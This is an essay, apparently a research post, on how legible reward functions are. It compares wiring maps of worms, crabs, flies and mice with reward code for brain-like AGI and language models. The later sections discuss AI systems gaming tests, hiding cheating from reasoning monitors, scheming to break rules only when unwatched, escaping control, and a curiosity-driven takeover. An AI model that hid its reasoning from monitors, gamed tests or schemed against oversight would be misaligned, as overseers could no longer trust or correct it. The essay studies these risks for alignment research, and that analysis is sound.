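Nobody has a wiring table for the steering subsystem, so nobody can check whether a reader could make sense of its 30,000 or so entries. Researchers have such tables for a few smaller nervous systems, including one with only 302 neurons. If people can't read a complete map that small, a short reward specification might not be much use to them either.

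The definition of legibility suggests a test. Someone uses the map to predict what the circuit will do in a case nobody has tried, writes down the prediction, and then runs the experiment. The prediction has to be more accurate than both an obvious guess and a prediction made the same way from a scrambled map.

In practice, a computer usually makes the prediction by simulating the circuit. If the simulation predicts correctly, the map contains enough information, but it may still be illegible, because the people running the simulation may not know why its prediction was right. If the simulation fails, a person with only the same map will probably fail too.

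### The worm

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. A map of every neuron and synapse in a nervous system is called a connectome. The work took a decade, and people traced neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey 2026, *Connectomes*). Nearly 40 years later, Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the functions of many of the worm's neurons were still unknown.

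Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, came close to running the test on the whole head. In 113 worms they used light to activate neurons one at a time, and recorded which other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of those possible. They also simulated the experiment, taking the connections from the map, the sign of each connection from gene activity, and the timing from standard assumptions. To compare the two, they used

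R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions would score 1. The map's predictions scored below 0, even after rescaling to fit as well as possible, so always guessing the average response would have been more accurate. The map still had some value, since pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly.

Randi and colleagues tested whether wrong assumptions about connection strengths explained the mismatch by letting a computer choose the strength and sign of every mapped connection to match the recordings. Agreement improved but stayed poor. Agreement was also somewhat better in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides in the usual way, which suggests that part of the mismatch comes from signals that never pass through a synapse. Some of these signals took effect in under a second. In one pair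 of neurons, the sending cell has the machinery to inhibit its partner with glutamate, but a neuropeptide makes the overall effect excitatory.

The worms in this experiment were immobilised and less active than normal, so the disagreement may be somewhat smaller in freely moving animals. Modellers have also done better on parts of the problem. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core set of neurons for forward and backward movement, and the simulated network is biased towards moving forward, as the real one seems to be. But the model relies on recordings of the circuit, which makes the task easier than working from the map alone.

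Neuropeptides matter in the hypothalamus too, as the lasting effect of NPY on hunger showed.

### The crab's stomach

The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles. Researchers have known its connections for decades and have measured its cells individually, so it is a better case than the worm for studying what remains unclear even with good measurements.

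In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one of its rhythms. The versions had the same cells but differed in the cells' properties and the strengths of the synapses. About 2% produced a rhythm within the range that experimenters had recorded in real animals, and the settings of these versions varied widely. A change in one current can make up for a change in another, so there is no single correct set of values.

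This partly supports the idea of a short specification. One line can describe what the circuit does ("these groups of cells fire in this order, about once a second"), and that line is the same for every successful version. A table that records each strength to 8 bits would include a lot of detail that makes no difference, but it wouldn't show which details those are. Two circuits with similar settings can also behave differently.

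Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave, also make a mapped circuit harder to read. In 1990 Patsy Dickinson, Christopher Mecsas and Marder found that a single neuropeptide could merge two of the lobster's separate stomach rhythms into one. The wiring hadn't changed, but a description of two rhythms would now be wrong. Randi and colleagues compare neuromodulation to choosing from a menu of possible circuits. A reader needs to know which circuits are possible and which neuromodulators are present.

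### A chip with a perfect map

The worm and crab examples leave open whether standard methods would reveal how a circuit works if the data were perfect. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand and that ran the Apple I and the Atari game console. Hobbyists had reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors from photographs, and the map was good enough to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and studied it as if it were a brain.

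Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as adding, that only some of the games need, so none of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

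Other methods also produced misleading or incomplete results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of the five that Jonas and Kording show has any direct role in setting it. An analysis of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Sorting transistors by their connections produced several "types", although the chip contains only one physical kind. Brain atlases sort cells by gene activity rather than connections, so this result is only a loose warning about them.

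The chip does have a short and legible description. Its programming manual lists 56 instructions, and a student can use them to predict what a new program will do. These methods didn't find that description, even with a map of the chip and a large amount of data. The hypothalamus could also have a readable description that they would miss.

There are reasons to be less pessimistic about brains. The simulated chip only started up the games, so the experiments covered a narrow range of what it can do. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they would have learned more from removing parts if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Neuroscientists who study hunger can do something similar by switching on one group of cells and measuring eating. Jonas and Kording also think that a guess about the right structure would be reasonably easy to test if someone had one. Keramati and Gutkin's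 formula was such a guess, and experimenters could then correct it.

### Predicting what makes a fly eat

The best evidence that a map can be enough comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain and the synapses between them. Each neuron has a voltage v in millivolts, which rests at −52, and an input g, which fades quickly. With time in milliseconds,

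20 dv/dt = −52 − v + g and 5 dg/dt = −g

The neuron fires when v passes −45. For each synapse onto a target neuron, a spike adds 0.275 millivolts to the target's g, or subtracts it if the sending neuron is inhibitory. In these equations, a single volley raises v by at most about 16% of what it adds to g. A resting neuron therefore needs about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once to fire, or fewer if they act repeatedly.

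All the neurons follow the same rule, and 0.275 is the only number that Shiu and colleagues chose freely. They set it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model therefore predicted which other neurons contribute to that response, but not the response itself.

| Prediction in Shiu and colleagues | Number tested | Correct |
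|---|---|---|
| Known feeding cell types respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Known feeding cell types can activate MN9 | 10 | 8 |
| Activating this cell type extends the proboscis | 11 | 10 |
| Activating this cell type does not extend it | 95 | 91 |
| Silencing this cell type weakens the response to water | 6 | 5 |
| Silencing this cell type does not weaken it | 5 | 4 |

Overall, 91% of the 164 testable predictions were correct. But most cell types don't extend the proboscis, so answering "no" for all 106 types in the activation experiment would have been right 87% of the time, compared with the model's 95%. The model also missed 4 of the 14 types that do extend it. Excluding this experiment, the success rate is 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the strengths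 were shuffled.

One result comes very close to a test of legibility. Researchers had thought that Ir94e neurons, a little-known group of taste neurons, attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding but not fully block the response to strong sugar. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies, both predictions held. The model also identified the known neurons for grooming the antennae, and correctly predicted that one group of touch sensors would barely activate a grooming neuron despite making 78 synapses onto it.

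The model's failures are more worrying for anyone who wants to read a hypothalamus, because the hunger neurons there are inhibitory, release neuropeptides, and represent an internal state. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron has no effect, and the model missed a cell type that probably works by inhibiting another inhibitor. It also missed a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides. It has no internal state, so it can't simulate a hungry or thirsty fly.

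### Newer fly models

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied the same equations and the same 0.275 to a map of another fly that includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs. They chose 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already knew, and wrote down before each test what would count as success. Seven pathways passed, four worked only in part or with something added, and four failed. One of the partial cases involves the neuron that triggers a fast escape. In the animal, this neuron drives its motor neuron partly through electrical junctions, which the map doesn't record. The simulated pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand.

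Two of the seven passes are doubtful. The steering neurons passed because activating them on one side sent more drive to the legs on that side. But in the simulated body, extra drive on one side turns the fly away from that side, whereas the real fly turns towards it. Minnick and colleagues report this themselves.

They then placed the network in a simulated body, where it reached 95% of 32 odour sources. A network with scrambled connection partners reached 18%. The wiring supplies only how attractive the odour is, and a hand-written rule computes the turn from the difference in odour between left and right. In a smaller arena, the fly reached every source when Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body (the fly's centre for learning about odours) and fixed the attraction at a suitable value by hand.

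Learning is the part closest to reward, and the simulation built from the map initially got it wrong. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main cells respond to an odour. In the simulation 68% did, and about as many fired with no odour at all. As a result, a punishment signal made the simulated fly avoid an odour whether or not the odour was present during training. The simulated fly learned properly only after Minnick and colleagues cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value, which they knew to do because others had measured the real response. They also supplied the punishment signal themselves and did not read a reward function from the map.

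Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, raises a broader doubt about comparisons with scrambled wiring. If a modeller adjusts the unmeasured properties of neurons until the real wiring works, then reuses them for the scrambled version, the comparison favours the real wiring. In one model of the mushroom body, the real wiring from its main cells to its output cells beat a scrambled version by 0.09 in memory accuracy, even when Liu tuned each separately. When Liu allowed only properties consistent with recordings from flies, the real wiring lost by 0.09. The model with the real wiring hardly learned at all in that range, so the loss reflects a fault in the model rather than in the fly.

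A fitted model can also perform well with the wrong mechanism. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 networks trained with the fly's visual wiring. Liu points out that two groups of these networks did the task almost equally well, although one type of motion-detecting cell preferred opposite directions in the two groups.

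Researchers have sometimes read a fly circuit's function from its map without a simulation. A review by Kyllmann and Keesey describes two types of visual neuron, each of which takes input from one kind of object-detecting cell and inhibits the other kind. From this pattern, researchers proposed that the circuit works as a switch between the two, and that the fly's level of aggression should affect it. Experiments supported both ideas. This is legibility in the full sense, but the review presents notable successes and doesn't count the guesses that failed. The researchers also needed experiments to test their reading, because mutual inhibition can produce a blend instead of a switch.

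### Maps of the mouse

Reading the mammalian steering subsystem would first require a map of it. Kyllmann and Keesey list whole-nervous-system maps for worms, the fruit fly and a few other small animals, but only partial ones for the mouse. The best-known mouse map, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which is part of the learning subsystem.

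For the hypothalamus and brainstem, anatomists mostly have coarser maps. They make these by injecting a tracer into one region and seeing where that region's fibres go, as the Allen Institute did across the mouse brain for a 2014 atlas. Such a map can show that one nucleus projects to another, but not which of the many cell types in each are in contact. Most entries in the wiring table are therefore still blank, and the cell-type atlases supply little more than its row names.

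A mouse brain has about 700 times as many neurons and 1,000 times as many synapses as a fly's, according to Kyllmann and Keesey. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, think detailed whole-brain simulations are likely many years away. They list other ways of inferring the brain's reward functions, such as working backwards from behaviour, and describe many of the proposals in their survey as embryonic.

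### Whether there is one reward signal to read

Even a perfect map would be hard to use if nobody knew which part of the circuit outputs the reward. Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as an arbiter that converts very different needs into a common currency of pleasure, pain and drive. If this is literally true, thirst, fear and loneliness should be combined into one number somewhere in the brain, and a researcher could record that number while varying the animal's situation. Dopamine neurons are the obvious candidates because they seem to broadcast the prediction error δ.

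The reward signal, r, is hard to isolate among the inputs to dopamine neurons. In 2016 Ju Tian, Naoshige Uchida, Mitsuko Watabe-Uchida and colleagues recorded from neurons that connect directly to the dopamine neurons of mice, in several areas including the hypothalamus and the striatum. Information about both reward and predicted reward appeared in several areas, and many single neurons carried a mixture of the two. So even if dopamine neurons compute δ by the textbook formula, no single input supplies r for the subtraction.

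Dopamine neurons also differ from one another, although some differences are compatible with a single reward. Will Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2020 that some neurons weigh good surprises more heavily than bad ones, and others do the reverse. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, and a neuron's prediction V rises by a(10 − V) after a 10 and falls by bV after a 0. It settles where the two balance:

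V = 10a / (a + b)

If a is three times b, the neuron's reward prediction is 7.5, and if b is three times a, it is 2.5. A reward of 6 is therefore 1.5 below the first neuron's prediction and 3.5 above the second's. Both neurons receive the same reward, though an observer might think from their responses that the rewards differ.

Other results are harder to explain with a single number. In 2017 Yuji Takahashi, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues swapped one flavour of milk for another that rats liked equally. Dopamine neurons responded to the swap even though the value of the reward hadn't changed. William Menegas and colleagues reported in 2018 that dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum reinforce avoidance of threats in mice. Activity in the dorsal raphe dopamine neurons behind the loneliness-like state also seems to be aversive to mice.

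These findings support the view that the brain has several teaching signals. The fly has something similar, with 307 dopamine neurons for reward and 16 for punishment in Liu's model. Mixing up the two groups' connections reduced memory accuracy by 0.22 to 0.40, depending on how Liu tuned the model. This was one of the few claims about wiring that held under every method of comparison. Marblestone goes further, with what he told Patel was a personal hunch that evolution may have built many training signals for different brain areas and switched them on at different stages of development. This idea is close to Byrnes's scheme of short-term predictors.

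Having several signals instead of one would make the specification only a little longer. A hundred drives that feed one reward need 100 weights, and the same drives feeding five signals need at most 500, or 500 bytes at 8 bits each. Legibility would suffer more, because the reader would also have to know what each signal teaches. The hunger program already seemed to need one signal for liking and another for action.

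Some researchers doubt that dopamine carries a reward value. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued in 2022 that it marks events whose causes are worth learning, and that animals learn by looking back from such an event to what preceded it. In 2023 Luke Coddington, Joshua Dudman and colleagues proposed that dopamine sets how fast mice learn from their actions rather than reporting a prediction error. Defenders of the prediction-error account have replied that some versions of it fit much of the same data, and the dispute is unresolved.

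If the doubters are right, a researcher could search the whole steering subsystem and find no variable corresponding to reward. The innate drives would still exist, because something has to make food and injury matter more than neutral events. But the specification would have to describe how each drive affects learning, such as which events it marks and how much it speeds learning up. The deletion test would then check whether removing a circuit changes what the animal learns. This version of the test works on any of the three accounts, so an experimenter can apply it without first deciding what dopamine signals.

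## Specifying a legible reward for brain-like AGI

The reward function of a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical machine that uses the brain's main learning algorithms, doesn't have to be the same length as the human one. Evolution had to encode the human reward function in a genome, and nobody needed to read it. The AGI's programmers would write its reward function themselves, so they could leave out thirst and the fear of snakes, give every detector a plain name, and explain each line in a comment.

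Programmers could also produce a reward function much less readable than the brain's if they trained a network with billions of weights to score the machine's behaviour and used it as the whole function. Small mistakes would matter too. If someone swapped the +1 and the −1 in AlphaZero's reward rule, the same learning algorithm would train AlphaZero to lose.

### Three groups of drives

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives that programmers might write into three groups. One group contains whatever a learner needs to become generally intelligent, and his main candidate is curiosity. A learner that gets reward only for rare successes may never stumble on the first one. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player makes a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, defeated early game-playing agents for this reason. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues beat the average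 human score by adding a bonus for unfamiliar screens. If f is a network with fixed random weights, and g is a network that trains to copy it, the bonus for a screen s is

‖f(s) − g(s)‖²

Because g copies f badly on screens it has rarely seen, the agent gets a larger bonus for reaching new ones. The rule takes a few lines and is easy to read, but a reader can't predict the bonus for a particular screen without knowing what the agent has already seen.

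Besides curiosity, Byrnes's list includes the drive to attend to human speech and activity, and some signals that help to set up the learning subsystem. He describes these signals too vaguely for anyone to say how many lines they would take. In an Asterisk essay, Marblestone adds that the machine would need short-term predictors if its rewards were to involve learned concepts. These predictors would be tiny, at about 46 bits each. If Byrnes's list is roughly complete, this group might fit in under a hundred lines, not counting the detectors. Programmers could later switch curiosity off, because an experienced machine that wants to invent a better solar cell will look for information once it has learned that information helps.

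The other group is the rest of the human set, from hunger and pain to awe and the sense of fairness. A complete copy would be as long as the human specification, however long that is, but programmers can choose what to include. A machine that doesn't eat or drink doesn't need 25 lines for hunger and thirst. Programmers would probably most want to copy compassion and guilt, which are also the hardest to read, since the sketch for compassion relies on a variable, `friend`, that nobody has defined. Byrnes expects AGIs to lack these drives unless researchers work out how the drives operate and persuade developers to include them.

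Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested learning from the maternal instinct, which lets a baby control a much more capable adult. Marblestone thinks this could become a research programme, though a speculative one. Programmers would need to find out which signals identify the baby, then decide what should count as the baby for a machine.

The remaining group contains drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance:

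```
reward = balance_now - balance_before
```

This is about as short and readable as a reward can be. Byrnes thinks it would work for a while and then fail catastrophically, once the machine was competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Anyone reading the line could calculate exactly how much reward the machine would get for the theft. Byrnes puts a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants in the same group. That drive would be far more useful, but nobody knows how to write it, so its length is unknown.

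### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts. Rewards for winning at chess, scoring in a video game and balancing a pole are behaviorist. These rewards are easier to read than other kinds because a person can check their inputs by looking at the world.

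In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that behaviourist reward functions will produce machines that scheme, meaning they act cooperatively while looking for chances to escape control. Such a reward can penalise lying only when a person or a detector notices it. Suppose a machine has ten chances to break a rule and gains 1 point each time it gets away with it. Its supervisors watch on two of the ten occasions and subtract 10 points each time they catch it. The machine loses 12 points overall if it breaks the rule every time, but gains 8 if it does so only when unwatched.

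| What the machine does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always breaks the rule | 8 − 20 = −12 |
| Never breaks the rule | 0 |
| Breaks the rule only when nobody is watching | 8 |

Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would still leave the last total at 8. If the machine can learn to tell when someone is watching, the reward favours breaking the rule in secret.

Developers could set traps, where the machine seems to be unobserved but is being watched. Byrnes thinks traps are useful as a check but won't change what the machine wants. He compares the machine to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes. If a riot left the gates open and a bus was waiting outside, the prisoner would still get on, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail.

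One objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody is watching", so training might settle on the simpler policy. Byrnes replies that existing algorithms already learn exceptions when these earn more reward, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a reward function that gets smarter along with the machine. Byrnes concedes that capable monitors might stop the machine from drifting far, but he still expects it to learn to avoid getting caught, because no monitor catches everything. He admits that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the strategy that earns the most reward. No one can test the argument on a brain-like AGI yet.

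The alternative is a reward that depends on the machine's internal states. Byrnes thinks that human social drives work this way, and gives an example in *Reward Function Design* (December 2025). A supernatural being offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that will vaporise a distant planet of happy aliens, and no one would find out. He would refuse, partly because he finds the thought of their suffering unpleasant, whereas a behaviourist reward would depend only on the tea.

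A reward of this kind is legible only if the internal states it depends on are legible. Some of these states are fairly easy to read. The curiosity bonus depends on a prediction error, and the programmers know what that number measures because they defined it. Songbirds provide a biological example. Young birds memorise an older bird's song, and dopamine neurons then respond according to how close each practised note comes to the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The memory is learned, but a researcher with a recording of the older bird has a good idea of what the memory contains.

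A penalty for thinking about deceiving someone would be much harder to read:

```
reward -= d * deception_readout(thoughts)
```

Here `deception_readout` has to find a learned concept among unlabelled states and keep finding it as the machine learns. Training against the readout could also make it less reliable, because the penalty falls whether the machine stops planning to deceive or the readout stops detecting its deceptive plans. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar effect in a coding agent that wrote out its reasoning in English. They penalised the agent when a second model found plans to cheat in that reasoning. After a lot of this training, the agent often still cheated but no longer mentioned it. Written reasoning differs from a network's internal states, so the experiment suggests a risk for the readout but doesn't establish it.

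In Byrnes's account of compassion, the predictor learns only when innate detectors confirm that a person is present. As a partial defence, programmers could similarly let `deception_readout` learn only from cases in which they had independently established whether the machine was deceiving anyone. They would still have to find enough such cases.

### An audit of 20 lines

The reward function below has terms for curiosity, attention to speech, and human approval. Its numbers are invented. `model.error` is the machine's recent prediction error, from 0 to 1, and `attention["audio"]` is the share of its attention on the microphone. The operator has "good" and "bad" buttons.

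```
 1  CURIOUS_UNTIL = 50_000_000
 2  A, B, C = 0.2, 0.3, 1.0
 3  def curiosity(model, step):
 4      if step > CURIOUS_UNTIL:
 5          return 0
 6      gain = model.error_before - model.error_now
 7      return max(0, gain)
 8  def speech(audio, attention):
 9      if speech_net(audio) < 0.9:
10          return 0
11      return attention["audio"]
12  def approval(button, operator_present):
13      if not operator_present:
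14          return 0
15      return {"good": 1, "bad": -1}.get(button, 0)
16  def reward(s):
17      r = A * curiosity(s.model, s.step)
18      r += B * speech(s.audio, s.attention)
19      r += C * approval(s.button, s.operator_present)
20      return r
```

At 50 bytes a line, the code is about 1 kilobyte. Line 9 calls `speech_net`, a trained classifier with 10 million weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 10 megabytes, 10,000 times as much as the code. An auditor would find the following:

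| Lines | Reading confirms | Testing confirms | Neither confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curiosity stops after 50 million steps | Whether the machine keeps learning afterwards | That it stops before curiosity becomes dangerous |
| 2 | One step can earn at most 1.5 and lose at most 1 | Which term pays most in the test surroundings | That the weights suit surroundings nobody has tried |
| 3–5 | No curiosity reward after the cutoff | That the step counter works | That the machine can never alter the counter |
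| 6–7 | A fall in prediction error pays, and a rise costs nothing | How much a given room or task pays | What the machine will find surprising later on |
| 8, 10 | Sounds that score below 0.9 pay nothing | That the microphone feeds the classifier | |
| 9 | Only the threshold | The error rate on recordings like those in the test | Which other sounds count as speech |
| 11 | More attention to sound pays more | That the attention figure is accurate | That the machine is learning from what it hears |
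| 12–14 | Approval pays only when an operator is present | That the presence sensor works | That nothing could fool the sensor |
| 15 | "Good" pays 1 and "bad" costs 1 | That the buttons work | That a press means the operator freely approves |
| 16–20 | The three terms add up, and nothing else pays | That the program returns this sum | That the three terms cover what the programmers want |

Reading the code also turns up two mistakes that are easy to make, one of them in line 7. If the prediction error is 0.8 in a crowded market and 0.2 in a quiet room, the machine's error falls by 0.6 each time it goes from the market to the room, and it earns a curiosity reward. When it goes back, its error rises by 0.6, but `max(0, gain)` turns the loss into 0. It can therefore earn reward indefinitely by walking back and forth without learning anything. Without `max`, the gains and losses would cancel,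 apart from discounting, as they do in Keramati and Gutkin's formula for hunger.

The other mistake is in the weights. Approval has the largest weight, but it can add much less reward than the speech term. If the operator presses "good" once every 100 steps, approval adds an average of 0.01 a step, while full attention to a nearby radio adds 0.3, 30 times as much. The programmers could switch off the speech term once the machine understands language, as they already do for curiosity. An auditor can find these mistakes without running the machine, which is good evidence that short, readable code is useful.

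The speech classifier is different. If it made no mistakes on 10,000 test recordings, the auditor could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar recordings is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But the machine can also make sounds unlike those recordings. Suppose one strange noise in a million fools the classifier. A test of 10,000 random noises would have only a 1% chance of including one, but a machine that made 10 million would produce about ten. Training also isn't a random search, because it reinforces whatever earns reward. Byrnes points out that trained classifiers are notorious for odd outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and that the learning algorithm will find and exploit them. A penalty for unfamiliar inputs might help, but he thinks it would also stop the machine from coming up with new ideas.

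Line 15 has no hidden weights, so a reader can see that it gives reward exactly when someone presses "good" while the sensor reports an operator. In *10. The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes warns that a reward button could lead to a machine that tortures people until they press it. This behavior is predictable from the code, but an auditor has to think to ask about it.

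Reading line 1 isn't enough to tell whether its number is right, because the right number depends on the machine. Byrnes argues that curiosity becomes dangerous in a capable AGI, which might cover the Earth with computers to find more digits of π. He worries that developers will have to find the cutoff by trial and error, on machines that may be trying to deceive them.

### How developers reward language models

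Language model developers already use rewards that differ greatly in legibility. In 2025 and 2026 these included learned reward models, written rubrics and automatic tests, often in combination.

To build a learned reward model, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a network to give the preferred answer a higher score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first answer is

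1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

so a lead of 2 points means a preference of about 88%. The reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT had 6 billion weights as early as 2022. An auditor can read the instructions that the human judges received, and can try out answers to see how they score. Nobody can read the function itself. It is like an audit in which `speech_net` is the whole program.

A rubric is a list of criteria in ordinary language, and another language model usually checks each answer against them. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics as training rewards for medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for evaluating models, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten each. At 100 bytes a criterion, that is nearly 5 megabytes. A doctor could open it anywhere and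 understand it, so it is legible despite its length. But the grader that applies the criteria is a neural network, and its mistakes are part of the reward.

Byrnes imagines a 700-page philosophy book on what it means for an AGI to act ethically, and says nobody has any idea how to translate it into code that outputs a reward. Developers could now have a language model grade the machine's actions, using the book as a rubric. That would produce a number, but the machine would be learning to satisfy the language model's interpretation of the book. Byrnes's objection to trained classifiers would apply to this grader too.

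Automatic tests are the most legible of these rewards. In January 2025 DeepSeek described training the R1-Zero model with rules that checked its final answers to maths problems, ran its code, and checked the format of its output. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at that stage because R1-Zero might learn to exploit them. DeepSeek later used one for general questions when training the full R1 model.

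Models also exploit tests. *Reward Function Design* describes a reward for passing unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for their code. A model could earn it by replacing the tests with a line that always returns `True`. Baker and colleagues found that their agent had learned to end a program before its tests could run. The reward code was readable in both cases, and anyone who had thought of the trick could have predicted that it would be rewarded.

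Byrnes cautions against treating language models as a guide to brain-like AGI. He argues that they get most of their abilities from imitating human text, which is why they usually interpret instructions sensibly even when the reward has errors. When developers train on human feedback, they also limit how far the reward can change the model. Brain-like AGI would have to learn what to do mainly from its reward, and it couldn't learn much under such limits. This difference may be shrinking. Byrnes expects heavier use of automatic tests to dilute the influence of imitation, and he notes that models trained with such tests have often lied and cheated.

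### Whether more drives would be safer

Chen and Macosko think that AI developers give their systems too few objectives. Evolution gave animals many opposing drives that act as checks and balances, while developers train a language model first and add a reward model afterwards. Chen and Macosko suggest that the alignment problem, getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, may be one of "architectural under-specification".

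Byrnes retells an old story about a Soviet shoe factory that shows why they could be right. The factory got a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny ones. Adding a term for the range of sizes would have fixed that problem. But the machine can sacrifice anything its reward leaves out, which is nearly everything when the reward is one line long.

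But adding terms to a reward doesn't automatically produce balance. Suppose a machine has 12 hours to divide among three activities, which give 1, 0.9 and 0.8 points an hour. It earns 12 points by spending all its time on the first and 10.8 by dividing the time equally, so it will ignore the other two. Adding 97 more activities that give less than 1 point an hour wouldn't change this. If each activity instead gives the square root of the hours spent on it, an equal division earns 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points, while spending all 12 hours on one earns about 3.5. The balance comes from diminishing returns, which hunger and thirst also have and which a programmer can write in a few characters.

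Chen and Macosko also provide some of the best evidence against relying on a rich set of drives. They describe how processed sugar, addictive drugs and social media hijack human drives that evolved in other conditions. Caribou still time their migration by the length of the day, although climate change has shifted the growth of the plants they eat. Chen and Macosko compare the human taste for refined sugar to an AI that was meant to win a boat race but drove in circles collecting power-ups because that scored more. People have a far longer reward function than that AI did, and they still find ways to exploit it.

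A longer reward also has more places for mistakes. Three terms can interact in three pairs, and a hundred terms in 4,950. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a common source of error is combining, in one reward function, what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help bring it about. Two of the three terms in the audited program are of the second kind. For example, its programmers rewarded attention to speech as a means to understanding speech, but the machine that sits beside the radio pursues attention to speech for its own sake.

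A short reward was good enough for the boat because someone could watch it, see what had gone wrong, and edit the reward. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, and thinks it will work until a machine can foresee the edit and plan around it. After that, programmers would need to find the gaps in advance. A short reward is quicker to search but leaves more to exploit, so the search matters more. The best compromise may be a reward of moderate length in which every term has diminishing returns and a reason that a reader can check. Nobody has shown that such a reward would be safe for a machine more capable than its programmers.

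### Degrees of legibility

A reward is legible to the extent that a reader can predict it. To make this exact, let S be a set of situations, r the actual reward in one of them, and r̂ the prediction of someone who has read the specification. The reward is legible over S, with tolerance ε and reliability p, if

P(|r̂ − r| ≤ ε) ≥ p

when the situations come from S. The reader must also do better than an obvious guess, as in the test for mapped circuits. The choice of S makes the largest difference, and it gives a scale:

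| Grade | Situations in which a reader can predict the reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An unlabelled network |
| 1 | Ordinary ones, like those in the tests | The 20-line program, and a learned reward model if the tolerance is loose |
| 2 | Also those that someone has searched for in order to break the code | AlphaZero's rule, the rise in a bank balance |
| 3 | Also those in which the reward depends on learned concepts | No known reward that depends on a concept such as deception |

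Grade 3 applies only to rewards that use learned concepts, so a behaviourist reward can't go beyond grade 2. The bank balance example shows that a high grade doesn't guarantee safety. Every term in the 20-line program except the speech term would reach grade 2, and an auditor could report the grades term by term.

Even a reward with the highest grade would not fully determine what the machine learns to value. Researchers therefore divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, where the reward function matches the designers' intentions, and inner alignment, where the learned value function, V, matches the reward. Byrnes notes that this division sometimes breaks down when the reward depends on thoughts. Reading the reward function's code helps with outer alignment but much less with inner alignment, because many value functions fit the same history of rewards.

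Suppose an operator has pressed "good" a thousand times and was pleased each time. One machine might have learned to value pleasing the operator, another the button press, and another the reward signal itself. All three fit line 15 and the record of rewards equally well. They would behave differently only in a new situation, such as the first time they could reach the button.

The machine may not think about reward at all. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training favours reasoning about how to get reward over behaviour that happens to earn it. In the model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. This is a hypothesis about trained systems, which the model doesn't test. If it is right, two machines with identical reward code could end up with different motives because one had more varied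 training.

People's values can differ greatly from what their reward function favors. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drugs would be intensely rewarding. Some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effect, so in a sense they edit their own reward function. Someone who had read in the human reward specification how highly it scores opioids would have expected these people to seek out the drugs instead.
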